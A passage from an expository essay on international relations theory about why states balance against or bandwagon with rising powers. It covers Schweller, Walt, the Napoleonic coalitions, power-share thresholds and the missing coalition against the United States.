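Schweller's main examples of states joining a stronger power come from the best-known attempts to dominate Europe, which writers on the balance of power usually cite as examples of resistance. Before Louis XIV attacked the Dutch in 1672, he bought support from many of the governments that had recently opposed him. Charles II of England was to receive £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden changed sides, and several German princes accepted subsidies. The Habsburg emperor had secretly agreed with Louis in 1668 to divide the Spanish empire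 between them, and in 1671 he promised to stay neutral.

Napoleon enlarged medium-sized German states such as Bavaria and Baden at the expense of tiny ones, and they joined his Confederation of the Rhine in 1806. After defeating the Russian army at Friedland in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander an alliance and control of Finland and the European part of Turkey if Russia joined his trade blockade of Britain. When Austria fought France in 1809, Alexander let Napoleon win.

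Hitler drew Hungary to his side by giving it pieces of Czechoslovakia. After receiving part of Slovakia in 1938, Hungary joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, which linked Germany, Japan and Italy, in February 1939. It took the rest of Ruthenia in March and left the League of Nations in April. Italy, Bulgaria, Japan and the Soviet Union also stood to gain from German victories. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return.

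Stalin's pact with Hitler shows how hard it can be to classify a state's choice. Stalin gained territory from it, but he may also have hoped that Germany would exhaust itself against Britain and France. Schweller admits that siding with an aggressor to divert an attack is almost impossible to distinguish from buck-passing.

Schweller's cases mix gain with fear more than his title suggests. Alexander had just lost a war when he accepted Napoleon's offer, and Hungary had reason to be wary of Germany. Schweller also chose famous cases in which many states joined the aggressor, so they cannot show how common bandwagoning is in general.

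All three rulers eventually met large coalitions. Schweller argues that Napoleon and Hitler provoked theirs by attacking their own partners and neutrals. In his view, the coalition that beat Napoleon would never have formed otherwise, and Hitler created the only alliance that could defeat him by going to war with both the Soviet Union and the United States in 1941. If so, they failed because they were reckless, and a more patient conqueror might have kept his allies.

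Napoleon's partnership with Russia and Hitler's with the Soviet Union were probably never going to last, because someone who wants to rule a continent will sooner or later want what his allies have. Britain was also fighting both men before they turned on these partners, although it could not have beaten either of them alone. But for several years both gained strength from states that balance-of-power theory would expect to oppose them.

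### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller's alternative theory, which he called "balance of interests", compares how much a state would sacrifice to gain more of what it values with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it already has. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives a negative number for satisfied states and a positive number for revisionist states, which want to change the existing order, by force if necessary.

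He gave the types animal names. Lions are satisfied great powers that will sacrifice a lot to protect their position but little to improve it. They balance when they must, but would rather another state did it. Lambs will sacrifice little for either purpose. They appease the aggressor, follow whichever side seems likely to prevail, or keep their distance. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to keep what they have and even more to gain, but they avoid risk, so they follow a stronger state. Wolves want what they lack so much that they will risk their survival to get it, and they start the bandwagons that other states join.

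Schweller's account of lambs helps explain why waiting can make sense for a weak state that knows an aggressor may eventually target it. Waiting gives the threat time to pass. The aggressor may exhaust itself or be satisfied, its growing strength may bring the great powers into the war, or its coalition may quarrel over the spoils. Its public may also tire of the cost and replace the government.

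Jackals follow any winner, including a satisfied power close to victory. States often rush to join the winning side near the end of a war, which Schweller calls piling on. Romania joined the Allies in 1916 after a Russian victory over Austria. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 to qualify for the conference that founded the United Nations.

The theory is a useful reminder that satisfied and dissatisfied states may react in opposite ways to the same rising power, but its measure is too simple to separate the types it is meant to identify. A state whose willingness to sacrifice is 1 for expansion and 2 for defense scores minus 1, and so does a state with values of 8 and 9. Only the first is a lamb, because the second would fight hard for both purposes. The types also mix what states want with how strong they are. Schweller puts France in the 1930s among the lambs, although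 it had one of the largest armies in Europe and went to war with Germany in 1939.

The theory has the same hindsight problem as Walt's perceived intentions, but for some governments there is evidence from the time. Mussolini wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, and Germany supported this while Britain and France did not, so he had a reason to side with Germany before it started to win.

### Governments that fear their own people

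A ruler may worry more about a coup or a rebellion than about a foreign army. In the example, suppose that A is financing a rebellion with a one-in-four chance of overthrowing C's ruler, and that A would stop if C joined it. The ruler cares about C's power only while he is in office. Waiting is still worth 20 units to C but only 15 to him, whereas joining A is worth 18 to both. So he joins A, even though waiting would be better for C.

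To explain some cases of bandwagoning, the political scientist Deborah Larson asked why countries in similar positions make opposite choices, with some strong states siding with a threat and some weak ones resisting it. She argued that a state's strength depends partly on its institutions and on whether people accept its rulers as legitimate. An insecure elite wants above all to stay in power, and siding with a threatening neighbour may help by ending the neighbour's subversion, weakening rivals at home, bringing economic help and letting the regime share in the stronger state's prestige. Yemen's union with Nasser in 1958 fits this account well.

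Steven David, another political scientist, developed a related idea called omnibalancing. Leaders in poor countries often face both internal and external threats, so they may appease a lesser enemy to resist the one most likely to remove them. David's examples include Ethiopia's move to the Soviet side in the 1970s. Moscow had armed Somalia, Ethiopia's hostile neighbour, so by siding with Moscow, Ethiopia's new military rulers deprived their enemy of its main arms supplier. David did not regard this as bandwagoning, because Ethiopia was not giving in to its main threat.

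According to Schweller, Walt replied that his theory already expected weak states to bandwagon, and that a country with an illegitimate government, poor institutions or little ability to raise money is a weak state. Walt also argued that a ruler who appeases one enemy to deal with a worse one is balancing against the greatest threat to his survival. Schweller found these replies convincing. He faulted the domestic critics for accepting Walt's definition and arguing only about which threats to include.

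Walt's answer works well for many of the cases, but partly because it stretches the idea of weakness. He counts political cohesion as part of power, so he can call almost any large country weak if it gives in because of trouble at home. And if the relevant threat may be to the ruler rather than the country, outsiders have to know a great deal about the ruler's domestic position to predict his choice, and that is much harder to observe than a country's size, weapons or distance from the threat.

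Finland, with fewer than four million people, refused Soviet demands for territory in 1939 and fought when the Soviet Union invaded. A theory based on material strength implies that so small a country would give way. Larson's account fits the case better, because most Finns accepted their government and it did not need Soviet help to stay in power. Finland's terrain and the size of the Soviet demands also mattered, however, so this case alone cannot settle which theory is better.

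### How often states join the stronger side

Whether states balance more often than they bandwagon depends on the period and on what we count. *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), a review essay that discusses Walt's book, concluded that the diplomacy of the 1930s does not support his view that balancing is more common, though it added that the decade was hardly typical. It also noted that Walt later softened the contrast, treating balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types and accepting that a state could align with one side and stay on good terms with the other.

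More recent evidence from the neighbours of China and Russia is closer to Walt's original finding. In *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, Motin found that few states in Asia and Europe had sided with either power. Those that did were in conflict with a third state and received little American help. This resembles the case in which C joins A because it fears B and has nobody else to turn to. Motin also separates states that accommodate a great power to survive from those that do so for profit, which allows for Schweller's motive. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, he explains these choices by the great power's offensive capabilities, the conflict with a third state and outside support, but not by the great power's perceived intentions, which Walt included.

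Ruggiero (2023) reached a different conclusion in a working paper on international disputes from 1816 to 2014. He estimated a formal model of who joins a conflict and found that countries bandwagon, or join the stronger side, so wars between unequal opponents tend to draw in more participants. The two findings may be compatible, because Motin studied whether states align with a threatening great power near them. A country that joins the stronger side in a dispute may instead be helping to punish a weak aggressor, as the large coalition against Iraq did in 1991. Schweller counts that coalition as piling on.

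Ruggiero also found that economic ties discourage third countries from joining wars. This keeps wars smaller but makes attacks more frequent, because an attacker that expects others to stay out has less to fear.

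## Why coalitions form late or not at all

A government that decides to resist a rising state usually needs partners, but each possible partner may prefer to wait, because if enough others resist, the danger recedes even for those that did nothing. Governments can therefore fail to stop a rising state even when all of them want to.

### Resistance as a collective good

Suppose a rising state has four neighbours of equal size, and each expects to lose 16 units if nobody resists. A neighbour that resists gives up 10 units and reduces the expected loss of each of the four, including itself, by 4 units.

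| Other neighbours that resist | One neighbour's total loss if it resists | Its total loss if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 16 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |

If all four neighbours resist, each loses 10 units, which is better than the 16 each loses if none resist. But whatever the others do, a neighbour does better by staying out, because resisting would lose it 10 units and save it only 4. So if each looks after its own interests, nobody resists and each loses 16.

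Economists call a benefit like this a collective good, because nobody can exclude those who did not contribute to it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups tend to provide too little of such goods. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, apply the same reasoning to balancing and expect it to be chronically undersupplied in a world without a central authority.

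One large member can change the result. Suppose one of the four neighbours is three times as big as the others and expects to lose 48 units. Each act of resistance saves it 12, so it will give up 10 to resist even if nobody helps. The other three still stay out. The large state loses 46 units in total instead of 48, so resisting is sensible but leaves it hardly any safer.

The large state can do better by paying its small neighbours to resist. If it offers 7 units to each one that does, resisting costs that neighbour only 3 and saves it 4. Each payment costs the large state 7 and saves it 12. All four states then resist, and the large state spends 31 units in total instead of losing 46. This only works if the large state has money to spare and can withhold payment from neighbours that don't fight.

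In war, unlike in this example, a coalition that is too small may achieve nothing. Suppose the four equal neighbours can stop the rising state only if at least three of them fight. A neighbour that fights beside only one other uses up 10 units and still loses the 16. It should fight only if it thinks the chance that exactly two others will join is above 62.5 percent. A government may therefore be willing to do its share but hold back because it doubts that the others will join or keep fighting after a defeat.

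### Passing the buck and following an ally into war

Real governments also have to guess how long their neighbours could hold out without help. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) argues that this guess largely determines whether states hang back or rush in. Waltz thought that when there are several great powers, states may pass the buck, as they did before 1939, or chain-gang, tying themselves so closely to a reckless ally that they have to follow it into war, as they did in 1914. Because his theory allows for both mistakes, it cannot predict which one a government will make. Christensen and Snyder were trying to fill that gap.

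Christensen and Snyder argue that the timing of a coalition depends on whether governments believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attack looks easy, an ally could fall within weeks, so its partners promise to fight from the first day. If defence looks strong, the partners wait, because the ally can probably hold out alone. Even if the aggressor wins, it will be exhausted, while the states that waited will have kept their full strength.

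Before 1914 most European soldiers expected a short war. France gave Russia very little support in Russia's 1909 quarrel with Austria over Bosnia. After a crisis with Germany over Morocco in 1911, the French became more afraid of fighting Germany alone than of being dragged into a Balkan war. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

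Around 1910 Russia's general staff expected Germany to attack eastward first, yet it resisted closer military ties with France. It then came to believe that Germany would attack France first. This gave Russia a chance to wait while the other two wore each other down, as some Russians recommended. But the army feared that France would collapse at once, so in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. The Germans moved two army corps from the western front and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, limited its first contribution to about four divisions and let France and Russia do most of the fighting until 1916.

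In the 1930s governments expected the next war to be slow, like the trench fighting of the First World War. Stalin said in March 1939 that Britain and France were stronger than Germany, and he planned to let the three fight it out. According to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin was astonished when France fell in 1940 and asked whether the French could not have put up any resistance at all.

France passed up a much better chance to fight Germany in 1938 than the one it took in 1939. In September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to attack Czechoslovakia, leaving eight divisions in the west and giving France an advantage of about seven to one there. Britain offered no help, and France did not fight. A year later, Germany had 35 divisions in the west and its fortified line had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283. France went to war over Poland anyway, mainly because Britain had promised to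 fight too. French leaders also chose not to extend their own fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because a complete line might have encouraged Britain to leave the fighting to them.

Before both world wars, beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage were nearly the reverse of the truth. Machine guns and trenches favoured the defender in 1914, and tanks and aircraft helped the attacker in 1940. Christensen and Snyder suggest that people were generalising from the last big war, and that generals, who tend to like offensives, were freer from civilian control in 1914.

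Ideological distrust cannot fully explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to unite against Germany, since republican France had allied with the autocratic Tsar. The lack of a Soviet border with Germany cannot fully explain it either, because Stalin acquired one in September 1939 and still left France to fight without him.

The French evidence is awkward for the theory, though. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told French ministers that attacking the German fortifications would be a "modernized Somme", but told the British that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the French used the supposed strength of defence partly as an excuse, but think they also sincerely believed that they and the British could together hold off Germany. Two wars are also too few to test a theory devised to explain them. Still, it gives a plausible reason why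 a rising state may face little resistance from neighbours who see the danger. They may have too much confidence in each other's defences.

### Governments too divided to respond

Unlike Stalin, most leaders have to persuade colleagues, voters or taxpayers before they can change course. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Schweller looked inside states for the causes of underbalancing, which means responding to a real threat too weakly, too late or not at all.

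Randall Schweller thought a state's willingness to resist depends on whether its leaders agree about the threat and the remedy, and on how badly rival factions divide them. Its ability to resist depends on how well society holds together and how secure the government is in office. A government that may fall next month will hesitate to raise taxes or call up reservists, even if its ministers agree that it should.

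France had most of these problems in the 1930s. When German troops entered Austria in March 1938, France had no government because its cabinet had resigned two days earlier. Many French conservatives feared communism more than they feared Hitler, so an alliance with the Soviet Union, the obvious counterweight to Germany, divided the country.

The same difficulty affects internal balancing. As Kaufman and colleagues point out, reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful groups within it, and those groups resist. Prussia, for example, did not seriously reform its army until after Napoleon crushed it in 1806.

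Schweller's explanation complements the collective-action explanation. A united country may still let others do the fighting, and a divided one may fail to act even when acting would clearly benefit it. But we can't say that a country underbalanced without knowing what response would have been sufficient. After Munich, Chamberlain moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack on Britain would probably fail. Critics who call his policy too slow have to weigh the gain in air defense against the loss of Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions.

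### The coalitions against France, 1792 to 1814

France fought six coalitions between 1792 and 1814, under the revolutionary governments and then under Napoleon, who took power in 1799. Britain belonged to all of them.

| Coalition | Britain's main partners | Others | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Spain, the Dutch | Russia sent no army against France | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
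| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, the Ottoman Empire | Prussia stayed neutral, and Spain was allied with France | Russia had left by 1800, and Austria made peace in 1801 |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia | Prussia stayed neutral, and Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg joined France | Austria made peace after Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | Austria stayed neutral | Napoleon overran Prussia, and Russia became his ally |
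| 1809 | Austria, Spain, Portugal | Prussia stayed neutral, and Russia was formally allied with France | Austria made peace after Wagram |
| 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sweden | Bavaria changed sides in October 1813 | The allies took Paris |

In 1805 Prussia stayed out of Austria and Russia's war against France, and in 1806 Austria stayed out of Prussia's. Each had reasons beyond saving money and lives. Prussia, Austria and Russia had been dividing Poland among themselves, and each worried about what the others might gain while it was fighting in the west. Some also accepted rewards from France. Austria received Venice when it made peace in 1797, and Prussia took Hanover, which belonged to the British king, after Austerlitz.

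Britain gave its allies £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812, according to *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck 2001). These subsidies helped bring Austria's army into the field in 1805, but they did not always lead to much fighting. In 1794 Prussia accepted British and Dutch money for an army of about 62,000 men and then did little with it against France, while other Prussian troops were suppressing an uprising in Poland. Britain stopped paying that autumn.

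In a 1996 article, the political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo found it mysterious that France's opponents had far greater resources and faced an obvious threat, yet did not balance effectively against Napoleon until after his defeat in Russia. In their view, he combined threats with rewards so well that other states could tolerate staying out of a coalition against him.

Whiteneck replied that they had underestimated British leadership. He described the choice facing a state like Austria as a game in which France always does best by threatening punishment. Without active British help, joining a coalition is the worst result for Austria and staying out is slightly better. If Britain provides money, ships and troops, joining becomes the best result and staying out the worst. Whiteneck also observed that most states that left the coalitions did so after losing battles, not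 because France had tempted them away.

The reply is strongest for Austria, which fought France four times before 1813 and lost each time. It is weaker for Prussia, which stayed neutral for a decade after 1795 when it could have joined two coalitions. Whiteneck also assumed the rankings in his game, so the game illustrates his explanation but does not test it. Britain supplied money in 1805 and money and troops in 1809, and both coalitions still collapsed within months.

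In 1812 Napoleon led more than half a million men into Russia and lost most of them. Prussia and Austria, which had both supplied troops for the invasion, could now turn against him at much less risk. Prussia did so in the spring of 1813. In May Napoleon beat the Russians and Prussians twice. Similar setbacks had broken up earlier coalitions, but this time neither country made a separate peace. Austria offered to mediate and joined the war in August, after Napoleon rejected its terms. For the first time, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia were all fighting France at once.

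The allies had also become better at fighting. Prussia had trained more reserves since 1806 and in 1813 raised a large militia by conscription. The British army in Spain and Portugal kept many French troops away from Germany. In October the allies heavily outnumbered Napoleon at Leipzig and defeated him.

In March 1814, at Chaumont in France, the four great powers agreed to keep 150,000 men each in the field and not to make peace separately. Britain promised the other three £5 million for the year, more than twice its average annual subsidy between 1803 and 1812. The treaty dealt with both problems in the earlier examples, since the money covered part of each ally's costs and the promises reassured each that the others would not leave. But the allies signed it only when they were already winning. Napoleon's losses in Russia probably mattered more than anything his opponents had agreed, and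 without them this coalition might not have formed.

### Schroeder and the realists' reply

The American historian Paul Schroeder's *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (International Security, 1994) examines European politics from 1648 to 1945 and argues that most threatened states did not balance if they could avoid it. Many hid by declaring neutrality, ignoring the danger or looking for a protector. Others bandwagoned, often for protection or a share of the gains. Some tried what Schroeder called transcending, which means removing the source of conflict through a general agreement on rules. States often balanced only after everything else had failed.

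Schroeder and Whiteneck disagree partly about classification. Whiteneck does not count a state as a bandwagoner if it submits after a crushing defeat and rejoins the fight when it can. This distinction is reasonable for studying what governments preferred, since Spain and Austria had little choice when they made peace. But as with Schweller's broader definition, the help itself matters most to the rising state, and about half of the army Napoleon led into Russia was not French.

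Some of Schroeder's critics accepted his evidence. *Correspondence* (1995), a letter to International Security, called it a noteworthy finding that states in the aggregate do not balance and that balances do not generally form. It conceded that this conflicts with one of Waltz's predictions, but faulted Schroeder's concepts and his reading of the theory.

Realists can also reply that Waltz's claim about outcomes survives even if most states hid. Europe's last five centuries fit this reply well, since no ruler kept control of the continent for long. But Waltz made a broader claim in 1993, that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Testing that claim requires looking beyond Europe.

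### State systems from Assyria to East Asia

Kaufman and colleagues set out to do this with eight case studies by specialists in politics and history. The studies cover the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The contributors also published a joint article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*.

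The editors treat states as a system when each has to take the others' behaviour into account. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. They call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and hierarchical if a single state dominates most of it, even if a few independent neighbours remain. Rome therefore counts as dominant although it never conquered the Parthians or most of the Germans.

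The editors define balancing strictly as action intended to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that allies with this potential hegemon against a local enemy is bandwagoning, even if the local enemy is the more immediate danger. Internal balancing also counts, including copying the leading state's methods. The editors examine both behaviour and results, so a case where states resisted and still lost would give the theory some support.

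The editors report that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also compared the cases with a larger database covering most of the known history of state systems, and they conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power does not hold outside Europe. Assyria dominated the Middle East by the seventh century BC, the Maurya empire controlled most of India by the third, and Qin had conquered its last rival in China by 221 BC.

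In 853 BC about a dozen kings, including those of Damascus and Israel, fought the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III at Qarqar in Syria and seem to have stopped him. Their coalition lasted about a decade, until the king of Damascus died and Israel's next ruler paid tribute to Assyria. More than a century after Qarqar, Damascus and Israel attacked Judah, apparently to force it into a new alliance, and Judah's king asked Assyria for help. By 720 BC Assyria had conquered Damascus and Israel, and Judah was paying tribute. Under the editors' definition Judah was bandwagoning, although its king was mainly worried about the armies outside Jerusalem.

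States could also balance against the wrong rival, as Rhodes did when it helped Rome, a case Hume noted. In 201 BC Rhodes and Pergamum appealed to Rome because Philip V of Macedon was a dangerous neighbour, and Rome's distance made it look safer than it was. The editors expect such mistakes to be common, because when several states are ambitious, weakening one often helps another.

China, the leading state in East Asia, faced less resistance. David Kang attributes the long stability of the region's state system to China's size, the benefits of trade and neighbours' acceptance of China's higher rank. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every state fears the strongest, though neighbours that could not have won may have had little reason to resist.

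To explain why some systems stay balanced while others come under one dominant power, the editors emphasise both the collective-action problem and how well a conqueror can govern the territory it takes. An empire that can tax and recruit efficiently in conquered provinces becomes stronger with each victory, while one that spends its strength suppressing revolts does not. Strong local identities make revolts more likely. Mountains and seas mattered in particular cases but had no consistent effect. The Aegean hindered Persia, but the Romans moved easily across the whole Mediterranean.

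Newcomers from outside a system can also restore the balance. Europe was unusually fortunate that Russia and later the United States, which had far more resources than most of the older powers, were drawn into its wars. Napoleon lost his army in Russia, and American forces helped to defeat Germany in both world wars. Europeans therefore gave the balance of power some credit that belongs to the size of the world outside the old European states. A system that already includes every major power has no such newcomers to restore its balance.

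## How much power provokes a coalition, and how much makes one futile

Whether the existing powers can stop a rising state without help from newcomers depends partly on how strong it already is when they begin to resist. Scholars have tried to estimate how large a state's share of power must be before others combine against it, and how large it must be before combining is pointless.

### The one-third threshold

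Waltz claimed that a state's strength drives other states to unite against it, but he did not say how much strength is enough. In *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, Levy and Thompson (2002) complained that scholars had rarely if ever tested the claim systematically. They chose a narrow version that they thought nearly all supporters and critics of the theory would accept: Europe's great powers combine against a state that threatens to dominate the continent.

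Levy and Thompson's 2005 study covers the years 1495 to 1999. They measured the strongest state's share of the great powers' combined army size and used alliance data to see whether the others had united against it. The others tended strongly to balance once the leader held about a third or more of the total, but not below that level. Levy and Thompson described this as a tendency, not a law, so a state above that level might still escape a coalition for a while.

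The result may help explain why historians find so many states that did not join coalitions against a rising power. A study that mixes years when the leader held a fifth of Europe's military strength with years when it held two-fifths will find less balancing than a study of the dangerous years alone.

A one-third share might matter because it affects how many states are needed to match the strongest one. In the earlier example of five states, B grew to 40 units while the other four stayed at 20 each. B then held exactly a third of the total, and any two of the others could match it. If B grows any further, matching it takes three.

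| Leader's share of the total | Share held by each of four equal rivals | Rivals needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 33.3% | 16.7% | 2 |
| 42.9% | 14.3% | 3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4 |

Three governments are harder to bring together than two, so rivals have a reason to act before the leader passes a third of the total. But that threshold depends on the number of great powers. If the leader faces six equal rivals, any two can match it only until it holds a quarter. The one-third figure comes from data on systems of different sizes, so it is better treated as a rough guide.

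Five centuries of European history provide less evidence than they seem to, because only a few states came close to dominating the continent. Each attempt lasted for years or decades, so many of the observations describe the same struggle. A large army may be a response to a coalition as well as a cause of one. The French army under Louis XIV reached its greatest size in the 1690s, when France was already fighting most of western Europe. A coalition that forms may still lose, as the first five against revolutionary and Napoleonic France did.

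### The security curve

Fiammenghi uses the one-third figure in a more general theory. He defines power as a state's total capabilities relative to those of others, and security as its probability of survival. He argues that as a state's power grows from almost nothing, its security rises, falls and then rises again.

A weak state becomes safer as it grows. It becomes a more useful ally, so others want its friendship, and it can bargain for better terms. Its rivals may dislike its growth, but the threat is too small to justify organising against it.

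A rising state's own allies may be the first to reconsider their support. Once the alliance is strong enough to deter attack, further growth does little to protect them and gives their leading partner more and more control over them, so some leave. Some neutral states join the opposing camp because they begin to fear that one side will win outright and force them to submit. Eventually each increase in the rising state's own strength provokes more opposition than it can offset. Fiammenghi calls the point where this begins the security threshold, and provisionally puts it at one-third of the system's military capabilities, at least for continental powers in Europe.

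If the state keeps growing, it may reach what Fiammenghi calls the absolute security threshold, beyond which no coalition could defeat it. Its rivals then have nothing to gain by resisting, so they bandwagon and the state becomes safer again. In principle, this should happen at 50 percent, when the state is as strong as all the others combined. Fiammenghi lowers the figure to about 45 percent because alliances take effort and resources to organise and run. The table gives some support for this, since four equal rivals can't match a leader with more than about 43 percent if even one of them stays out, and for six equal rivals the figure is just over 45 percent.

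The curve measures the total effect of other states' choices on the rising state's safety. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but Fiammenghi thinks this mattered little compared with what Austria, Britain and Russia did. He compares counting allies to judging a firm by how many goods it sells instead of by its profits.

Fiammenghi's best example is Germany. In 1887 a web of agreements arranged by its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, protected it. By 1908 Germany was much stronger but less safe. France had hardened its attitude, Britain was giving up its isolation, and Russia's alliance with France had become more clearly anti-German. Similarly, he thinks France was safest around 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, and in growing danger in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe.

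The curve could also settle an old dispute among realists. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think a state should gain as much power as it can, because only power makes it safe. Defensive realists think expansion often backfires, because rivals respond. A third group thinks one very strong state makes the system more stable. According to Fiammenghi, each is right about a different part of the curve. The United States could safely buy Louisiana from France in 1803 because it was still weak. Britain and Russia, the strongest powers after Napoleon's defeat, were close to the security threshold and had good reason to stop expanding.

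Britain's restraint also let it change sides freely, since it held almost no territory in Europe. It worked with France to restrain Russia in the 1830s, with Russia to restrain France in 1840, and with France against Russia again in the Crimean War. If Britain had tried to rule part of the continent, it would have had much more trouble finding such partners.

A state that has passed the security threshold can retreat, stay where it is or try to reach the absolute threshold. Fiammenghi thinks the last choice can be rational, although it makes the state less safe for a time. New rivals may appear even if the state stops growing, whereas a state that reaches the absolute threshold no longer has to fear any of them. A state that understands this may therefore have a reason to expand quickly.

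### What could refute the curve

If scholars raise the threshold whenever a strong state meets no coalition and lower it whenever a weaker one does, the theory can never be proved wrong. Fiammenghi warns against this and leaves the search for a reliable measure of dominance to later work. To test the theory, we would have to choose the measure of power, the list of states and both thresholds before looking at the results. The evidence would count against it if states that passed a third usually did not become less safe, or if states far above 45 percent often met coalitions that could beat them.

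His own figures do not yet meet this standard. He took the one-third threshold from Levy and Thompson's European data, so the same history cannot serve as an independent test. The 45 percent figure comes from William Thompson's definition of a system close to having only one great power, not from cases in which rivals gave up.

His judgements about security also rely on hindsight. In the summer of 1807, Britain was the only great power still fighting Napoleon, and an observer could reasonably have placed France near the top of the curve's final rise. France may look endangered at that point because we know what happened in 1812.

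Which states we count matters at least as much. By mid-1941 Germany controlled or had allied with most of the continent west of the Soviet Union. If we count only the countries in that region, Germany's share had probably passed 45 percent, and under the theory resistance should have ended. If we add the Soviet Union and the United States, its share was far below 45 percent, and the coalition that defeated it fits the theory well. Including both makes sense because they were already great powers, but an observer in the 1920s might not have counted the United States, which was then trying to stay out of Europe's conflicts.

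Fiammenghi also allows for cases like Rome, where a state crosses the middle of the curve because its rivals lose or it grows too fast for them to organise. He calls his argument probabilistic, so one such case does not refute it. But Rome, Assyria and Qin all reached hegemony, which suggests that the middle of the curve was less dangerous outside modern Europe. He expects a higher security threshold when there are only two great powers and thinks nuclear weapons may change the curve's shape. He would draw a flat line for European states today, since they no longer fear one another. These exceptions are sensible, but each leaves fewer cases for testing the theory.

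### Why no coalition formed against the United States

The United States is the main modern test of whether a state can become too strong for others to resist. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left it without an equal. In the early 1990s Waltz and Layne predicted that new great powers would soon rise to balance it. By 2006 Layne had admitted that they were wrong about the timing, though he still defended the reasoning.

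William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that beyond a certain concentration of power, a counterbalance becomes "prohibitively costly". Brooks and Wohlforth developed this view in *World Out of Balance* (2008). Geography is an important part of the argument because the states best able to challenge the United States are in Europe and Asia, close to one another and far from America. If one of them arms heavily, its neighbours are likely to worry about it before Washington does, and some will turn to the United States for help.

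Fiammenghi accepts this explanation and places the United States beyond the absolute threshold. He also explains why it met so little resistance on the way there. The Soviet Union roughly balanced it until 1991, and the Soviet collapse then left the United States dominant before other states had time to see it approaching the threshold and organise against it.

Military spending supports the view that the United States was too strong for a coalition to form against it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, it accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending in the mid-2000s. But Levy and Thompson measured armies. By that measure, the United States has been well below a third of the world total, and China has had more soldiers throughout this period. Their study would also lead us to expect no coalition, because the United States was not a dominant land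 power. The absence of a coalition therefore fits both the view that America was too strong and the view that it had the wrong kind of strength to provoke one.

Walt argues that the United States did not look threatening enough to provoke a coalition. It is far from the other major powers, and most of them did not expect it to conquer them. Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, added that America's democratic government and the institutions it built after 1945 restrain its power and give allies a voice. America also paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after the war and went on protecting it. When Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, urged European governments in 2010 to spend more on their armed forces, they declined. Fiammenghi suggests they had little reason to pay for protection that a country they did not fear was willing to provide.

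Layne, who doubts that benevolence protects a hegemon for long, gives practical reasons why his prediction failed. Russia, China, Germany and Japan had internal problems that limited what they could do. Second-rank powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Balancing against an established hegemon is also harder than balancing against a rising one. With these points, Layne comes close to conceding Wohlforth's argument, at least for the 1990s.

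Some scholars think that opposition did appear, but in a milder form. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), argued that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly given up arms build-ups and alliances against the United States because they did not fear for their sovereignty. The political scientist Robert Pape made a similar argument the same year. Both used the term soft balancing to mean restraining a stronger state through diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy. In 2003, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, and the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, but the United States invaded anyway.

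Brooks and Wohlforth objected in 2005 that governments often oppose a policy simply because they dislike it, or because opposition is popular at home. If all such opposition counts as balancing, the word loses most of its meaning. The objection is strong for Iraq, since many governments that opposed the war kept cooperating closely with Washington on other matters. To show that a government is balancing, we would need evidence that it wanted to reduce American power itself.

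Layne describes two other forms that are easier to identify. In economic prebalancing, a state first closes the economic and technological gap and puts off a military build-up that might provoke the leader too soon. He thought China was doing this. In leash-slipping, a state that does not expect the leader to attack it builds up its armed forces so that it can follow its own foreign policy. France under Charles de Gaulle fits this description well. It built its own nuclear weapons, and in 1966 it left NATO's military command but stayed in the alliance.

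Waltz held that a balance would still return in time. We can compare what the different explanations imply.

| Explanation for the missing coalition | If the American share of power falls | If American behaviour becomes more threatening |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is too strong | Resistance becomes more likely | Little change while the gap stays wide |
| It is not threatening enough | Little change | Resistance becomes more likely |
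| Others oppose it by softer means | Some turn to military means | Soft balancing grows, and becomes military if they fear for their sovereignty |
| It is only a matter of time | Resistance is already on its way | Resistance comes sooner |

### What has happened since

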